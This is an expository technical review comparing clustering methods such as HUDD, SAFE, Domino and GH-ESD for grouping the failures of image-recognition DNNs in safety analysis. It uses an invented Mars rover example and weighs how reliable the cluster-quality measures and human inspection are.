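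Attaoui and colleagues discuss a similar case in the SAFE paper, with ten images of an eye in an unusual position. The images form a cluster if MinPts is at most 10 and are treated as noise if it is higher. The researchers consider higher values unlikely because the program derives MinPts from the data. But with the MinPts of 9 from the head-pose example, a scenario with eight images would still be treated as noise if there were no similar images nearby.

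HUDD assigns every image to a cluster, which can hide a rare image among more common ones. If we apply Ward linkage to the same eight points, (12,0) is a cluster by itself when we stop at three clusters, but joins the three points around (6,6) when we stop at two. If a real cluster of a hundred images contained one such image, a sample of five would probably miss it.

### Choosing between them

The table compares the time and memory the two methods use. The SAFE researchers measured both for six DNNs, on the pools of additional images from which each method selects some for retraining.

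| | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the DNN | internal activations and weights | none |
| Time to compute heatmaps or features | 16 to 65 minutes | 2.5 to 3.5 minutes |
| Memory for heatmaps or features | 3.6 to 79 gigabytes | less than 75 megabytes |
| Shape of clusters | compact | any shape |
| Images outside all clusters | none | noise points |

An hour of computing matters little for a safety analysis done once, but it adds up when engineers repeat the analysis after every change to the DNN. HUDD also needs a distance for every pair of images in every layer, and the 5,371 failing images of the gaze DNN form 14.4 million pairs. Attaoui and colleagues ran SAFE on ten separately trained copies of most of the DNNs but did not repeat HUDD because the distances took too long to compute.

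They also suggest that heatmap distances can be imprecise. Only a small share of a layer's neurons may matter for a given error, and thousands of tiny differences in the other neurons can add up to more than the differences in the neurons that matter.

Cluster shape matters when a scenario changes gradually. Pictures of a head turning from straight ahead to sideways form a long, curved chain in feature space. DBSCAN can keep the chain in one cluster by linking neighboring images, whereas Ward linkage tends to split it into compact clusters. But a single cluster can combine images that engineers should judge separately, since the two ends of the chain may look very different and the DNN may make harmless errors at one end and dangerous ones at the other.

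The SAFE paper infers that the clusters have complex shapes from the share of core points. These made up about 90 per cent of the failing images for the drowsiness DNN but only 22 per cent for the head-pose DNN. This is weak evidence, because a dense, round cluster also consists almost entirely of core points.

The number of groups can depend heavily on the method. For a DNN that detects whether a person wears glasses, HUDD sorted 838 failing images into 14 clusters. SAFE found two clusters in each of ten runs, each with 758 to 933 failing images. At five images per cluster, an engineer would inspect 70 images with HUDD and 10 with SAFE. The smaller number saves work only if the DNN has just two failure scenarios.

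Engineers can also swap individual parts. In their 2023 comparison, Attaoui and colleagues replaced VGG-16 with other pre-trained networks and with *autoencoders*, which learn to compress an image and reconstruct it. They also tried *fine-tuning*, or further training the later layers of a pre-trained network on images from the task. They dropped HUDD's hierarchical clustering algorithm after it had a much lower Silhouette index than DBSCAN in a preliminary test on the head-pose DNN.

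Two of the replacements appear often in later work. *UMAP*, an alternative to PCA, links each image to its near neighbours and then arranges all images in a space with fewer dimensions, keeping linked images together. In the 2023 comparison, UMAP reduced each image to only two numbers. DBSCAN relies on density, which UMAP does not preserve, so a crowded region in UMAP's output may not have been crowded in the original space. The researchers nevertheless gave their best rating to a pipeline that combines UMAP with DBSCAN.

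*HDBSCAN* removes the need for a single distance threshold. It runs through many thresholds, records how clusters split and merge, and keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range. This helps when one scenario has hundreds of nearly identical images and another has a few dozen that are more varied, because a single threshold may not suit both.

DBSCAN recognises clusters by their density, which ORBIT evens out by requiring a minimum distance between the pictures in its archive. In the Mars experiment, that minimum was 12 units, and three quarters of the pictures from the flipping version had their nearest neighbour within 13.33 units. DBSCAN may therefore find one huge cluster or mostly noise if engineers apply it directly to the features that ORBIT used in its search. Different features, pictures from several runs, or UMAP may restore some contrast in density.

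### What "similar" should mean

Similarity in appearance or relevance may not match what a safety engineer cares about. Suppose the rover in the invented case photographs dark ground late in the day. In some pictures the DNN labels shadowed rocks as sand, and in others it labels shadowed sand as rock. SAFE may put these pictures into one cluster because they look alike, even though only the missed rocks endanger the rover.

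Clustering heatmaps does not separate errors by kind, and HUDD was not designed to do so. In one of the gaze clusters that Fahmy and colleagues describe, the eyes look straight at the centre. The DNN had no class for this direction, so it labelled some of the images "top left" and others "top centre". Another cluster contains the same "top centre" error with a different cause, a gaze close to the boundary with "top right".

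Grouping images by the cause of failure works better for repairing the DNN. All the images of eyes looking straight ahead, for example, need the same fix, a new output class. The kind of error matters more when deciding whether failures are tolerable, because the rest of the vehicle receives only the DNN's output and responds the same way whatever caused it.

Another approach is to split the failures by kind of error and then cluster each part by appearance or relevance. Fahmy and colleagues did something close to this for face landmarks. They divided the failing images into seven groups by the part of the face that contained the worst landmark, such as the mouth or the left eye, and ran HUDD on each group. The seven runs produced 71 clusters in total, compared with 14 to 20 for each of the other five DNNs, so inspecting five images per cluster would mean looking at 355 images. Engineers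 at IEE accepted the larger number because the task was complex.

Another way is to add the error to the feature vector. Let $v$ be the vector that describes an image's appearance, and let $e$ list the share of pixels affected by each kind of confusion, such as rock labelled as sand. With four classes, there are twelve possible confusions. The combined distance is

$$d(a,b)^2 = \lVert v_a - v_b\rVert^2 + \lambda^2\,\lVert e_a - e_b\rVert^2$$

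The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the error counts, and it has to be large. In the earlier example of the missed rock and the phantom rock, the DNN mislabelled 6 per cent of the pixels each time, in opposite directions, yet the two error vectors are only 0.085 apart. Neighbouring pictures in an ORBIT archive are about 13 units apart in appearance, so $\lambda$ would have to be about 150 for the difference in error to matter as much as the difference in appearance.

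HUDD and SAFE have no term for the kind of error, and a team that adds one should compare the clusters that several weights produce. More weight on the error makes groups smaller. If a scenario has twelve images, six with each kind of error, and MinPts is 9, separating the errors can turn all twelve into noise.

Both approaches need ground truth, which suspected failures lack. Attaoui and Pastore needed it too when they checked whether two image generators had covered the same kinds of Martian scene, because clustering the images tended to group them by colour rather than by the objects they showed. They therefore extracted features from the ground-truth label maps with the pre-trained network ResNet50, reduced them with UMAP and clustered them with DBSCAN. The teams that ORBIT is meant for do not have such maps.

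Even with label maps, some clusters were imprecise. A few contained pictures from only one generator, but the researchers inspected these pictures and concluded that they resembled others in mixed clusters. Label maps also leave out light and shadow. A sunlit rock and a shadowed rock of the same shape have identical maps, so clustering the maps alone could not reveal that the DNN fails only in shadow.

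The DNN's own label maps are always available, but they contain its errors. If the DNN labels a rock as sand, the picture may join a cluster of ordinary sand. The flipping signal is more useful because the places where its two label maps disagree show which classes are in doubt. If one map has rock where the other has sand, the DNN may have missed a rock or predicted one that is not there. Engineers could add these disagreements to the feature vector, without labelling anything, to separate pictures with a disputed rock from those with a disputed boundary between soil and sand.

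### Including the images that the DNN got right

If engineers cluster only the failing images, they learn what those images have in common, but not whether the correctly labelled images share it. Suppose 30 failing images show rippled sand. If the test set contains another 2,970 images of rippled sand that the DNN labels correctly, it fails on 1 per cent of all the rippled-sand images, and the ripples are probably not the cause. If it labels only two others correctly and there are no more, the failure rate is 94 per cent.

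*Slice discovery* methods address this by analysing correct and failing images together. A *slice* is a set of images that share a characteristic, and the methods look for slices on which the model does badly. For example, some models for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors usually insert during treatment. These models often make mistakes on images without a drain, where missing a collapsed lung could be fatal.

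Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, present a method that builds the kind of error into the clustering. It represents images with a network such as CLIP, which researchers trained on pictures together with their captions. It then fits a *mixture model*, which describes the data as a blend of overlapping groups and gives each image a probability of belonging to each of them. The program looks for the groups that maximise

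$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j} P(S_j)\;P(z_i\mid S_j)\;P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

For image $i$, $z_i$ is the feature vector, $y_i$ the true class and $\hat y_i$ the predicted class. $S_j$ is slice $j$. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the error counts. When $\gamma$ is zero, only appearance matters, and as $\gamma$ grows, images in the same slice increasingly have the same true and predicted classes.

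Suppose that in one slice 90 per cent of the images truly show rock and 90 per cent of the predictions are sand. The two class terms multiply to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for a missed rock and to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for a phantom rock that looks the same. With $\gamma = 1$, the missed rock therefore fits the slice 81 times better.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with natural images, medical images and brain recordings, each with at least one slice on which they knew the model did badly. Domino found the slice in 36 per cent of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It can also describe a slice by picking the closest match from a list of phrases. For natural images, that phrase was the correct name or a synonym in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the type of slice.

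In their comparisons using trained models on natural images, features from pre-trained networks worked better than the activations of the model under test. Among the ten images that fitted a slice best, the share that actually belonged to it was nearly 15 percentage points higher. This favours SAFE's approach over HUDD's, though HUDD uses relevance scores rather than plain activations. The gap was much smaller where the model relied on a misleading clue, like the chest drain, probably because its activations then contain information about that clue.

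The other comparison supports grouping images by the kind of error. A baseline that sorted images only by true and predicted class did better than Domino's mixture model when a misleading clue caused the failures in natural images. The mixture model was clearly better on rare or badly labelled subgroups.

### Testing failure scenarios described in words

Domino requires one true class and one predicted class per image, but a street scene has many objects, and the DNN may detect most of them and miss one. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses each object separately and replaces clustering with plain-language hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

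A large language model suggests some of the hypotheses from a description of the task. Others come from captions that a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input, writes for parts of the images. For each object and each hypothesis, the program then asks the vision-language model whether the hypothesis is true of that object. It compares the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" to get a value between 0 and 1:

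$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more frequent as $c$ rises. The program therefore takes the objects with $c$ above 0.5, sorts them by $c$, moves a window along the list and fits a straight line inside each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

This test can be too lenient if the windows are small. If five objects have values of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the DNN fails only on the last, that single error produces a fitted slope of 20, a hundred times the required minimum. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. It performed about as well, so a safety team loses little by using it.

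The method's most useful feature for hazard analysis is that it treats missed objects and phantom objects as separate kinds of failure. To test it, three computer-vision researchers defined 21 kinds of failure for object detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning objects to these and to another 21 for pixel labelling. Of the ten objects that best matched each kind of failure, 79 per cent were correct for missed objects and 64 per cent for phantom objects. HiBug2, a 2025 method that combines short tags such as an object's colour or position, reached 72 and 51 per cent.

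Sentences also gave engineers less to read than tags. GH-ESD produced 102 failure descriptions, and a language model judged 74 per cent of them relevant to a known kind of failure. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36 per cent were relevant. However, the test data were cleaner than real data, because the researchers had replaced all predictions outside the defined failures with the correct answer, which removed any unexplained errors that could have distorted the results.

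Rare scenarios are a problem here too. The data contained too few examples to confirm or reject the hypothesis that the detectors fail on cars behind dense trees. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete and that statistics may not reveal failures that are under-represented in the data. *FailureAtlas* (2025) raises the same objection to slice discovery on fixed test sets, and creates new test inputs to search for the weaknesses of image generators.

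Other recent methods keep the clusters and use language models to describe them. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, VISLIX (2025) clusters image regions and has a language model describe each cluster for a human expert. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a teacher model repeatedly clusters the latest failures of a small vision-language model and updates a catalogue of the smaller model's weaknesses. The catalogue is used to guide training rather than to judge hazards.

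For a rover team, the main obstacle to slice discovery is that an ORBIT archive has no ground truth and few images that the DNN labels well. A labelled set of real images, such as the 966 test images from AI4MARS, provides both. The team could run slice discovery on that set and cluster the archive by appearance, though it would first have to check that a vision-language model can tell bedrock from sand.

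## Checking whether the clusters can be relied on

Judging a cluster by five of its images works only if the others show the same situation. For a safety analysis, the clusters must also cover every situation in which the DNN fails, even those that only a few images show. A clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not these conditions hold.

To check the clusters, researchers need images on which a DNN fails for reasons they already know. The Luxembourg group obtained such images by altering pictures so that a DNN would fail on them, and by using simulator settings to identify situations likely to confuse a DNN.

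### Purity and coverage

The *purity* of a cluster is the largest share of its images that belong to a single failure scenario. For a cluster $C$ with $|C|$ images, of which $|C_f|$ belong to scenario $f$, it is

$$P(C) = \max_{f}\frac{|C_f|}{|C|}$$

*Coverage* is the share of known failure scenarios that at least one cluster captures. In their 2023 comparison, Attaoui and colleagues count a scenario as captured if it accounts for at least 90 per cent of the images in some cluster.

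Suppose 96 failing images from a rover show three scenarios, and an algorithm sorts them into three clusters of 32:

| Cluster | Shadowed rock | Rippled sand | Lens glare | Purity | Scenario captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | shadowed rock |
| 2 | 0 | 29 | 3 | 0.91 | rippled sand |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 20 | 0.63 | none |

The average purity is 0.84. Coverage is two thirds, because glare makes up only 63 per cent of the third cluster. Coverage would be 100 per cent under a looser rule, where each cluster captures its most common scenario, so an auditor should ask which rule a team used.

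High scores can still mislead. An algorithm that put every image into its own cluster would score 100 per cent on both measures but would save no work. A scenario also counts as covered if one small cluster captures it, even if most of its images are elsewhere. And purity measures whether failures share a cause, not whether they are the same kind of error, so a completely pure cluster can still mix missed rocks with rocks detected where there were none.

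### The comparison of 99 pipelines

A pipeline combines a source of features, a way of shortening the feature vectors and a clustering algorithm. Attaoui and colleagues used eleven sources of features: four pre-trained networks, each with and without fine-tuning, an autoencoder and two kinds of heatmap. They shortened the vectors with PCA, with UMAP or not at all, then clustered them with DBSCAN, HDBSCAN or K-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. That makes 11 × 3 × 3 = 99 pipelines.

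The six DNNs detect gaze direction, drowsiness, head pose, unattended children and the positions of other cars, and predict steering angles. For all six, the researchers added random noise to test images, blurred them, darkened them, or shrank them inside a black border. For the head-pose DNN, they also drew a mask, a hand, sunglasses or eyeglasses on the face. For the DNN that detects unattended children, they placed an everyday object, such as a handbag or a washing machine, on the rear seat. These nine causes of failure produced 29 scenarios across the six DNNs, 24 of which affect the whole image.

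The researchers altered only images that the DNN had got right, so they could attribute each new failure to the alteration. Each scenario had 20 to 90 images. They also mixed in some of the DNN's natural failures, but when they computed the scores they ignored clusters with no altered images.

| Features, without fine-tuning | Shortened with | Algorithm | Average purity | Average coverage | Clusters |
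|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.3% | 96.7% | 174 |
| ResNet-50 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.9% | 93.3% | 179 |
| Inception-V3 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 90.7% | 100% | 161 |
| Xception | UMAP | DBSCAN | 88.8% | 90.0% | 97 |
| VGG-16 | not shortened | K-means | 93.2% | 77.9% | 19 |
| HUDD heatmaps | UMAP | DBSCAN | 63.1% | 76.7% | not reported |

Attaoui and colleagues recommend the first pipeline, mainly because it handled infrequent scenarios best. It captured 28 of the 29 scenarios but needed 174 clusters, about six per scenario. They estimate that it saves 91 per cent of the inspection work, assuming that looking at a whole cluster takes no longer than looking at one image. If engineers look at five images per cluster, they may have to inspect 870 of the 1,990 altered images, which would save only a little over half the work.

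Fine-tuning the feature network cut the average purity of the recommended pipeline's clusters from 94.3 to 40.4 per cent, according to the appendix by Attaoui and colleagues. They had fine-tuned the networks on images without the alterations, to mimic causes of failure that nobody had foreseen. They suspect that the networks lost general features that would have helped to recognise, for example, an unfamiliar object.

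Heatmaps also did poorly, and Attaoui and colleagues suggest this is because heatmaps cannot capture causes that affect every pixel. Two blurred faces, one with a shadow on the mouth and the other with a shadow on the eyes, may produce different heatmaps even though blur caused both failures. Most of the planted causes affected every pixel, so the test favoured methods that compare the pictures themselves.

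Some of the published figures conflict. One table lists five K-means clusters for the head-pose DNN, but the appendix says the same pipeline covered seven of its eight scenarios, which would take at least seven clusters. A summary table gives the HUDD pipeline an average purity of 99 per cent for gaze, drowsiness and head pose, while the appendix lists between 59 and 70 per cent for each. Anyone choosing between the lower-ranked pipelines can recompute the scores with the code and notebooks that Attaoui published in *DNN Explanation for Safety Analysis*.

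### Rare scenarios

In the main test, all scenarios for a DNN had the same number of images. To see what happens when some scenarios are rarer, Attaoui and colleagues built ten new sets of failing images for each DNN, choosing the number of images per scenario at random. They called a scenario infrequent if it made up less than 18 per cent of the set, the median share.

The recommended pipeline covered all the frequent scenarios and 85 per cent of the infrequent ones. The other three pipelines with UMAP and DBSCAN covered 71 to 82 per cent of the infrequent ones, and K-means with VGG-16 features covered 51 per cent.

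A situation that accounts for 15 per cent of all failures is not rare, so the results at lower shares matter more. At shares between 5 and 20 per cent, the recommended pipeline still covered more than 90 per cent of the scenarios, but no pipeline did well below 5 per cent.

In the invented rover case, each cluster contains 32 of the 800 images, or 4 per cent. If every cluster were a separate scenario, all 25 scenarios would fall in the range where the pipelines did badly. That may be too pessimistic, because DBSCAN depends on the number of similar images, not on their share of the set. The sets in the experiment were often small. The drowsiness DNN, for instance, had fewer than 20 images per scenario, so 4 per cent meant only a few images. The experiment did not separate the effect of a small share from that of a small number of images.

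### Failures that nobody planted

Attaoui and colleagues also tested the pipelines on natural failures of the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose DNNs. The images came from simulators, so the researchers knew the settings used to generate each one. They assumed that a DNN would tend to fail near certain values of these settings, such as a gaze angle on the boundary between two directions, and treated each such value as a scenario.

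The recommended pipeline had an average purity of 87 per cent and covered all of these scenarios, which would include a head-pose scenario with only six failing images. The pipeline that combined HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity, 92 per cent, and covered 91 per cent of the scenarios. Heatmaps may therefore be more useful for natural failures than the results on planted failures suggest.

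This test was weaker than the one with planted failures. It used the looser coverage rule, so a scenario only had to be the most common one in a cluster. The researchers also left out failing images they could not link to any scenario. These images made up 44 per cent of the failures for drowsiness and 45 per cent for head pose, and they may have the causes that are hardest to recognise.

High purity was also easier to reach. For the drowsiness DNN, 279 of the 283 remaining images belonged to the same scenario, an unrealistic eye with the pupil mostly behind the eyelid, so almost any way of grouping them would produce nearly pure clusters. Putting all the images for each DNN into a single group gives an average purity of 55 per cent over the three DNNs. Pipelines with fine-tuned networks, UMAP and DBSCAN scored between 52 and 55 per cent, so by this measure their clusters were no better than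 leaving the images in one group.

### Checking clusters against simulator settings

The 2022 paper on SAFE used simulator settings differently. If a cluster captures a real situation, its images should have similar values for at least one setting, such as the angle of the head. Attaoui and colleagues measured how much the variance of a setting $p$ falls within a cluster $C$:

$$R(p, C) = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of } p \text{ in } C}{\text{variance of } p \text{ among all failing images}}$$

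A value of 0.9 means that the setting varies only a tenth as much within the cluster as among all the failing images. But images can share a setting that has nothing to do with the failure. The researchers therefore also listed *unsafe values*, near which they expected the DNN to fail. They considered a cluster to point to a plausible cause if a relevant setting had less than half the variance it had among all the failing images and its average within the cluster was close to an unsafe value. Finally, they counted the unsafe values for which there was at least one such cluster.

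| | Gaze | Drowsiness | Head pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters in which the variance of some setting fell by 90%: SAFE | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| The same: HUDD | 93% | 29% | 82% |
| Clusters that point to a plausible cause: SAFE | 86% | 100% | 90% |
| The same: HUDD | 86% | 57% | 88% |
| Unsafe values captured: SAFE | 92% | 64% | 80% |
| The same: HUDD | 71% | 50% | 60% |

The figures for SAFE are medians over ten separately trained copies of each DNN, while those for HUDD come from one copy. On the first two measures, SAFE's advantage is large only for drowsiness. SAFE formed 26 clusters in that case and HUDD formed 14, and smaller clusters are more likely to contain similar images.

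Some clusters would pass the test for a plausible cause by chance. The boundaries between gaze directions are 45 degrees apart, and an average within 11.25 degrees of a boundary counts as close, so half of all possible angles qualify. A cluster with a narrow range of gaze angles around a random direction would therefore pass half the time, even without counting the other settings. The 86 per cent for gaze is higher than that, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if clusters rarely passed by chance.

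The missed values matter more for a safety analysis. For drowsiness, SAFE mostly missed values of the gaze angle, which has little to do with whether the eyes are open. For head pose, both methods missed two extreme positions. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that the eyes and the shape of the head are hard to see in such images, so some of the images end up in the wrong cluster. However, their 2023 paper lists no failing images for one of the two positions, so the methods may have had no failures to find there.

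### Similar pictures and shared causes

The recommended pipeline, like SAFE, uses only the pictures. In the test with planted failures, it would probably have grouped the blurred pictures together even if the DNN had labelled them all correctly. The purity of 94.3 per cent therefore shows that the pipeline can sort pictures by an obvious alteration, but it is weaker evidence that the pipeline can identify why a DNN fails.

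Many of the alterations were very conspicuous, such as a blur with a radius of 30 pixels and a black border around shrunken pictures. Natural causes of failure can be much subtler, such as a shadow that changes the apparent shape of a nose. The recommended pipeline had its lowest purity, 79.7 per cent, on the DNN for detecting unattended children. That DNN's pictures show the rear seats of different cars with different people and objects. Martian landscapes may pose similar problems, but the comparison did not test this because all six DNNs were for cars and none of them labels every pixel.

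The planted failures do have a great advantage, because the researchers saw the DNN succeed before the alteration and fail after it. Engineers can make the same comparison with a real cluster. If its images suggest that shadows are the cause, they can darken the shadows in similar scenes that the DNN labels correctly and brighten them in the failing ones. If the output doesn't change in either case, the shadows may be a coincidence.

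### Counting faults by counting clusters

Other researchers use clusters to count a DNN's *faults*, meaning the distinct causes of its failures. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021) described each misclassified image by its VGG-16 features and its true and predicted classes, reduced the dimensionality of these vectors with UMAP, and clustered them with HDBSCAN. They found between 85 and 187 clusters across six pairings of a DNN with a dataset, and treated each cluster as one fault.

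They tested this with two DNNs trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of the ten largest clusters, they retrained the DNN on its original training data plus 85 per cent of the cluster. They then measured its accuracy on the remaining 15 per cent and on the other clusters. The DNN had misclassified all these images before retraining, so its initial accuracy on them was zero.

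| | Remaining images of the same cluster | Images of other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

The gap of about 39 percentage points is good evidence that images in a large cluster share something that affects the DNN's output. This evidence is more direct than the purity results because it depends on how the DNN behaves. It shows that training on some images in a cluster helps with the others, but not that the failures have the same cause. Images in a cluster tend to look alike and have the same true class, so training on most of them may correct the DNN's output on the rest even if the original errors had different causes.

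Aghababaeyan and colleagues explain the accuracy on the other clusters by suggesting that fixing one fault partly fixes related ones. If so, we would expect adding some clusters to improve this accuracy more than adding others, yet for the first DNN it stays between 27 and 29 per cent whichever cluster they added. Retraining may instead change the network's output for many borderline images. The researchers could have checked this by retraining without any added images, or with randomly chosen failures, but they report no such comparison.

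Plots of the images' feature values also showed common patterns within each cluster. This is weak support, since the algorithm had grouped the images by those same features. The retraining covered only the ten largest clusters for each DNN, out of 187 and 177. The first DNN's clusters average about 15 images, so the remaining 15 per cent of a typical cluster would be about two images.

Later work relies on these fault counts. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, present a method for choosing which unlabelled images to label so that they reveal as many different faults as possible. They apply the same clustering procedure and obtain 319 faults for a DNN trained on CIFAR-10 and 5,801 for one trained on ImageNet. A selection counts as revealing a fault if it includes at least one image from the corresponding cluster. With 100 images from CIFAR-10, CAFD revealed 75 faults and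 the best competing method revealed 68. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues cite the earlier experiments for the claim that a cluster corresponds to a fault.

Counts like these are useful for comparing test methods, but they may greatly overstate the number of causes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues treat the number of clusters as a minimum number of faults. In the comparison of 99 pipelines, however, the recommended pipeline produced 174 clusters for 28 known causes, and one with HDBSCAN produced 284 for 24. If a fix reduces the number of clusters from 25 to 20, a safety team cannot conclude that there are five fewer dangers, because the algorithm may only have merged some groups. The number of clusters also does not show what the errors can cause.

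### Checks when the causes are unknown

A rover team doesn't know the causes of its failures, so it can't compute purity or coverage for its clusters. The Silhouette index can't replace these measures, because it gives compact groups high scores regardless of what their images have in common. The team can still check in several ways how far to trust its clusters.

One is to run the clustering again with a different feature network, other values of MinPts, another random seed for UMAP, or a tenth of the images left out. To compare two runs, the engineers can match each cluster $A$ from the first with the most similar cluster $B$ from the second and compute the overlap:

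$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose 28 of the 32 images of shadowed rocks stay together in the second run and seven other images join them. The two clusters then share 28 of their 39 distinct images, an overlap of 0.72. If the cluster instead splits in half, the overlap is 0.5, but the split only means more inspection. A merger with a larger cluster is worse, because five images drawn from the combined cluster may not include a shadowed rock.

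The SAFE experiments used ten copies of each DNN, and the number of clusters varied across copies from 14 to 31 for gaze and from 20 to 30 for head pose. Part of this variation comes from the DNNs rather than the clustering, because each copy had its own training data and its own failures. A team that retrains its DNN should expect similar variation, and cannot assume that cluster 7 before retraining corresponds to cluster 7 afterwards.

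Stable clusters can still be wrong. If a network represents Martian scenes mainly by their colour, clustering may produce the same colour groups in every run. Switching from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 may not help, because both were trained on ImageNet.

Planting known failures is a more informative test. The engineers alter labelled images on which the DNN does well, keep those on which it now fails, and add them to the real failures before clustering. They can then compute purity and coverage for the planted images. The alterations should be as subtle as the causes the team worries about, such as a slightly longer shadow beside a small rock, because strong blur would make the test too easy. In the invented case, the team could plant 32, 16 and then 8 images of the same kind among the 800. If the clustering recovers the group of 16 but loses the group of 8, the team knows roughly how rare a scenario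 can be before the method misses it. A rover team needs real images with label maps, or a simulator that supplies them, because it must know that the DNN was right before the alteration.

The team can also check the clusters without ground truth by using the simulator settings behind ORBIT's pictures to test whether the camera's position or orientation varies less within a cluster than among all the pictures. To see how often this happens by chance, it can shuffle the pictures into random groups of the same sizes and repeat the calculation. If the random groups show lower variation almost as often as the clusters do, the result is weak evidence that the clusters are reliable.

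These checks don't cover noise points, the images that the algorithm left out of every cluster. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deleted all of theirs, which made up between 3 and 9 per cent of the misclassified test images. That is reasonable for counting faults but risky for a hazard analysis. If 5 per cent of the rover's 800 images were noise points, there would be 40, as many as the engineers inspect from eight clusters. They can look at all 40 and group them by hand. If two or three show the same situation, that is enough reason to generate more images like them.

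DBSCAN can also place rare images in another scenario's cluster as border points. Engineers can list each cluster's border points and inspect those farthest from their nearest core point.

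## Inspecting a few images per cluster

Engineers inspect a few images from each cluster and name the failure scenario, such as small rocks in shadow, from what the images have in common. They also look for the worst prediction error, because a decision to tolerate the cluster applies to every image in it. Five images may be enough to name a scenario that most of the cluster shows, but engineers who inspect only five can easily miss an error that occurs in only a few images.

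Attaoui and Pastore advise inspecting about five images for both purposes, but the evidence for that number comes from a study of naming.

### Where the number five comes from

SAFE's estimate of how much work clustering saves assumed that engineers would look at five images per cluster. To check this assumption, Attaoui and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 19 PhD students at the universities of Luxembourg and Ottawa. Each student answered three questions, one with 5 images, one with 10 and one with 15. Each question showed a random selection of images from one cluster and concerned a different DNN (gaze, drowsiness or head pose). All the images were of simulated faces or eyes.

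The students chose from a list of sentences, such as "The eyes are abnormally open", to describe what the images had in common. They could tick several sentences or "None of the above". The researchers compared the students' answers with the unsafe simulator values from their own test of the clusters.

| Images shown | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 of 19 (89%) | 67% to 99% |
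| 10 | 16 of 19 (84%) | 60% to 97% |
| 15 | 14 of 19 (74%) | 49% to 91% |

The paper reports only percentages, and the counts and intervals are calculated from them. Its tests found no significant difference between 5 and 10 images (p = 1) or between 5 and 15 (p = 0.4), but with 19 students, only a very large difference would have been significant. The study therefore found no evidence that five images are worse than fifteen for naming a scenario, but its results are compatible with one reader in three naming it wrongly. It also doesn't show that five is the minimum, because no student saw fewer.

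Attaoui and colleagues consider 89 per cent a lower bound for experienced engineers, who would know the subject better than the students did. But engineers would also have a harder task, because a rover team has to come up with its own description of an unfamiliar landscape, while the students only had to recognise the right sentence on a list.

The researchers suggest that the students did worse with more images because there was more to take in and because a larger sample was more likely to include images without the cluster's common feature. Such images distract someone who is naming the scenario, but they may be the most important ones in the cluster for someone looking for hazards.

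### How often people misread groups of failures

A description can fit the images in a cluster and still be wrong about where the DNN fails. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this by checking people's descriptions against more images. Fifteen computer-science students with some machine-learning experience looked at groups of photographs, each with one kind of object, such as giraffes or broccoli, and with marks on the photographs in which a model had missed it. The students described in their own words the kind of photograph on which the model did badly.

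There were 60 groups of 20 photographs each. Some came from Domino, the slice discovery method described earlier, and some from a similar method called PlaneSpot. The rest were random selections of the model's errors. Three students described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

For each description, the researchers searched for photographs that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photographs of the same object. They found enough matching photographs (at least 15) for 136 descriptions.

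| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's result was significantly better than the result for random errors. Even so, more than a quarter of the descriptions of its groups were wrong. An engineer who acted on a wrong description might collect images or add a safeguard for a situation that the DNN handles well.

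The students' descriptions fitted about as many photographs from PlaneSpot as from Domino, but far fewer of the PlaneSpot descriptions were correct. Across the two methods, the number of photographs a description fitted was almost unrelated to whether it was correct (a rank correlation of 0.06). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, only 60 per cent were correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods select the failures from a larger group of similar photographs, most of which the model may handle well. A description of a cluster made up only of failing images could likewise fit many images that the model handles well.

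The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 per cent of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three descriptions differed for 30 per cent. One group they agreed on showed broccoli on pizza.

These results may be too favourable for rare scenarios. The researchers excluded 44 descriptions because they could not find enough matching photographs, and descriptions of unusual situations are especially likely to have few matches.

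A safety team can reduce such mistakes by having two engineers independently describe each cluster before comparing notes. Johnson and colleagues also propose tools that look for counterexamples. If the description is "small rocks in shadow", the rover team should look for labelled images that fit it and that the DNN gets right. If there are many, the description is too broad or the shadow is not the cause.

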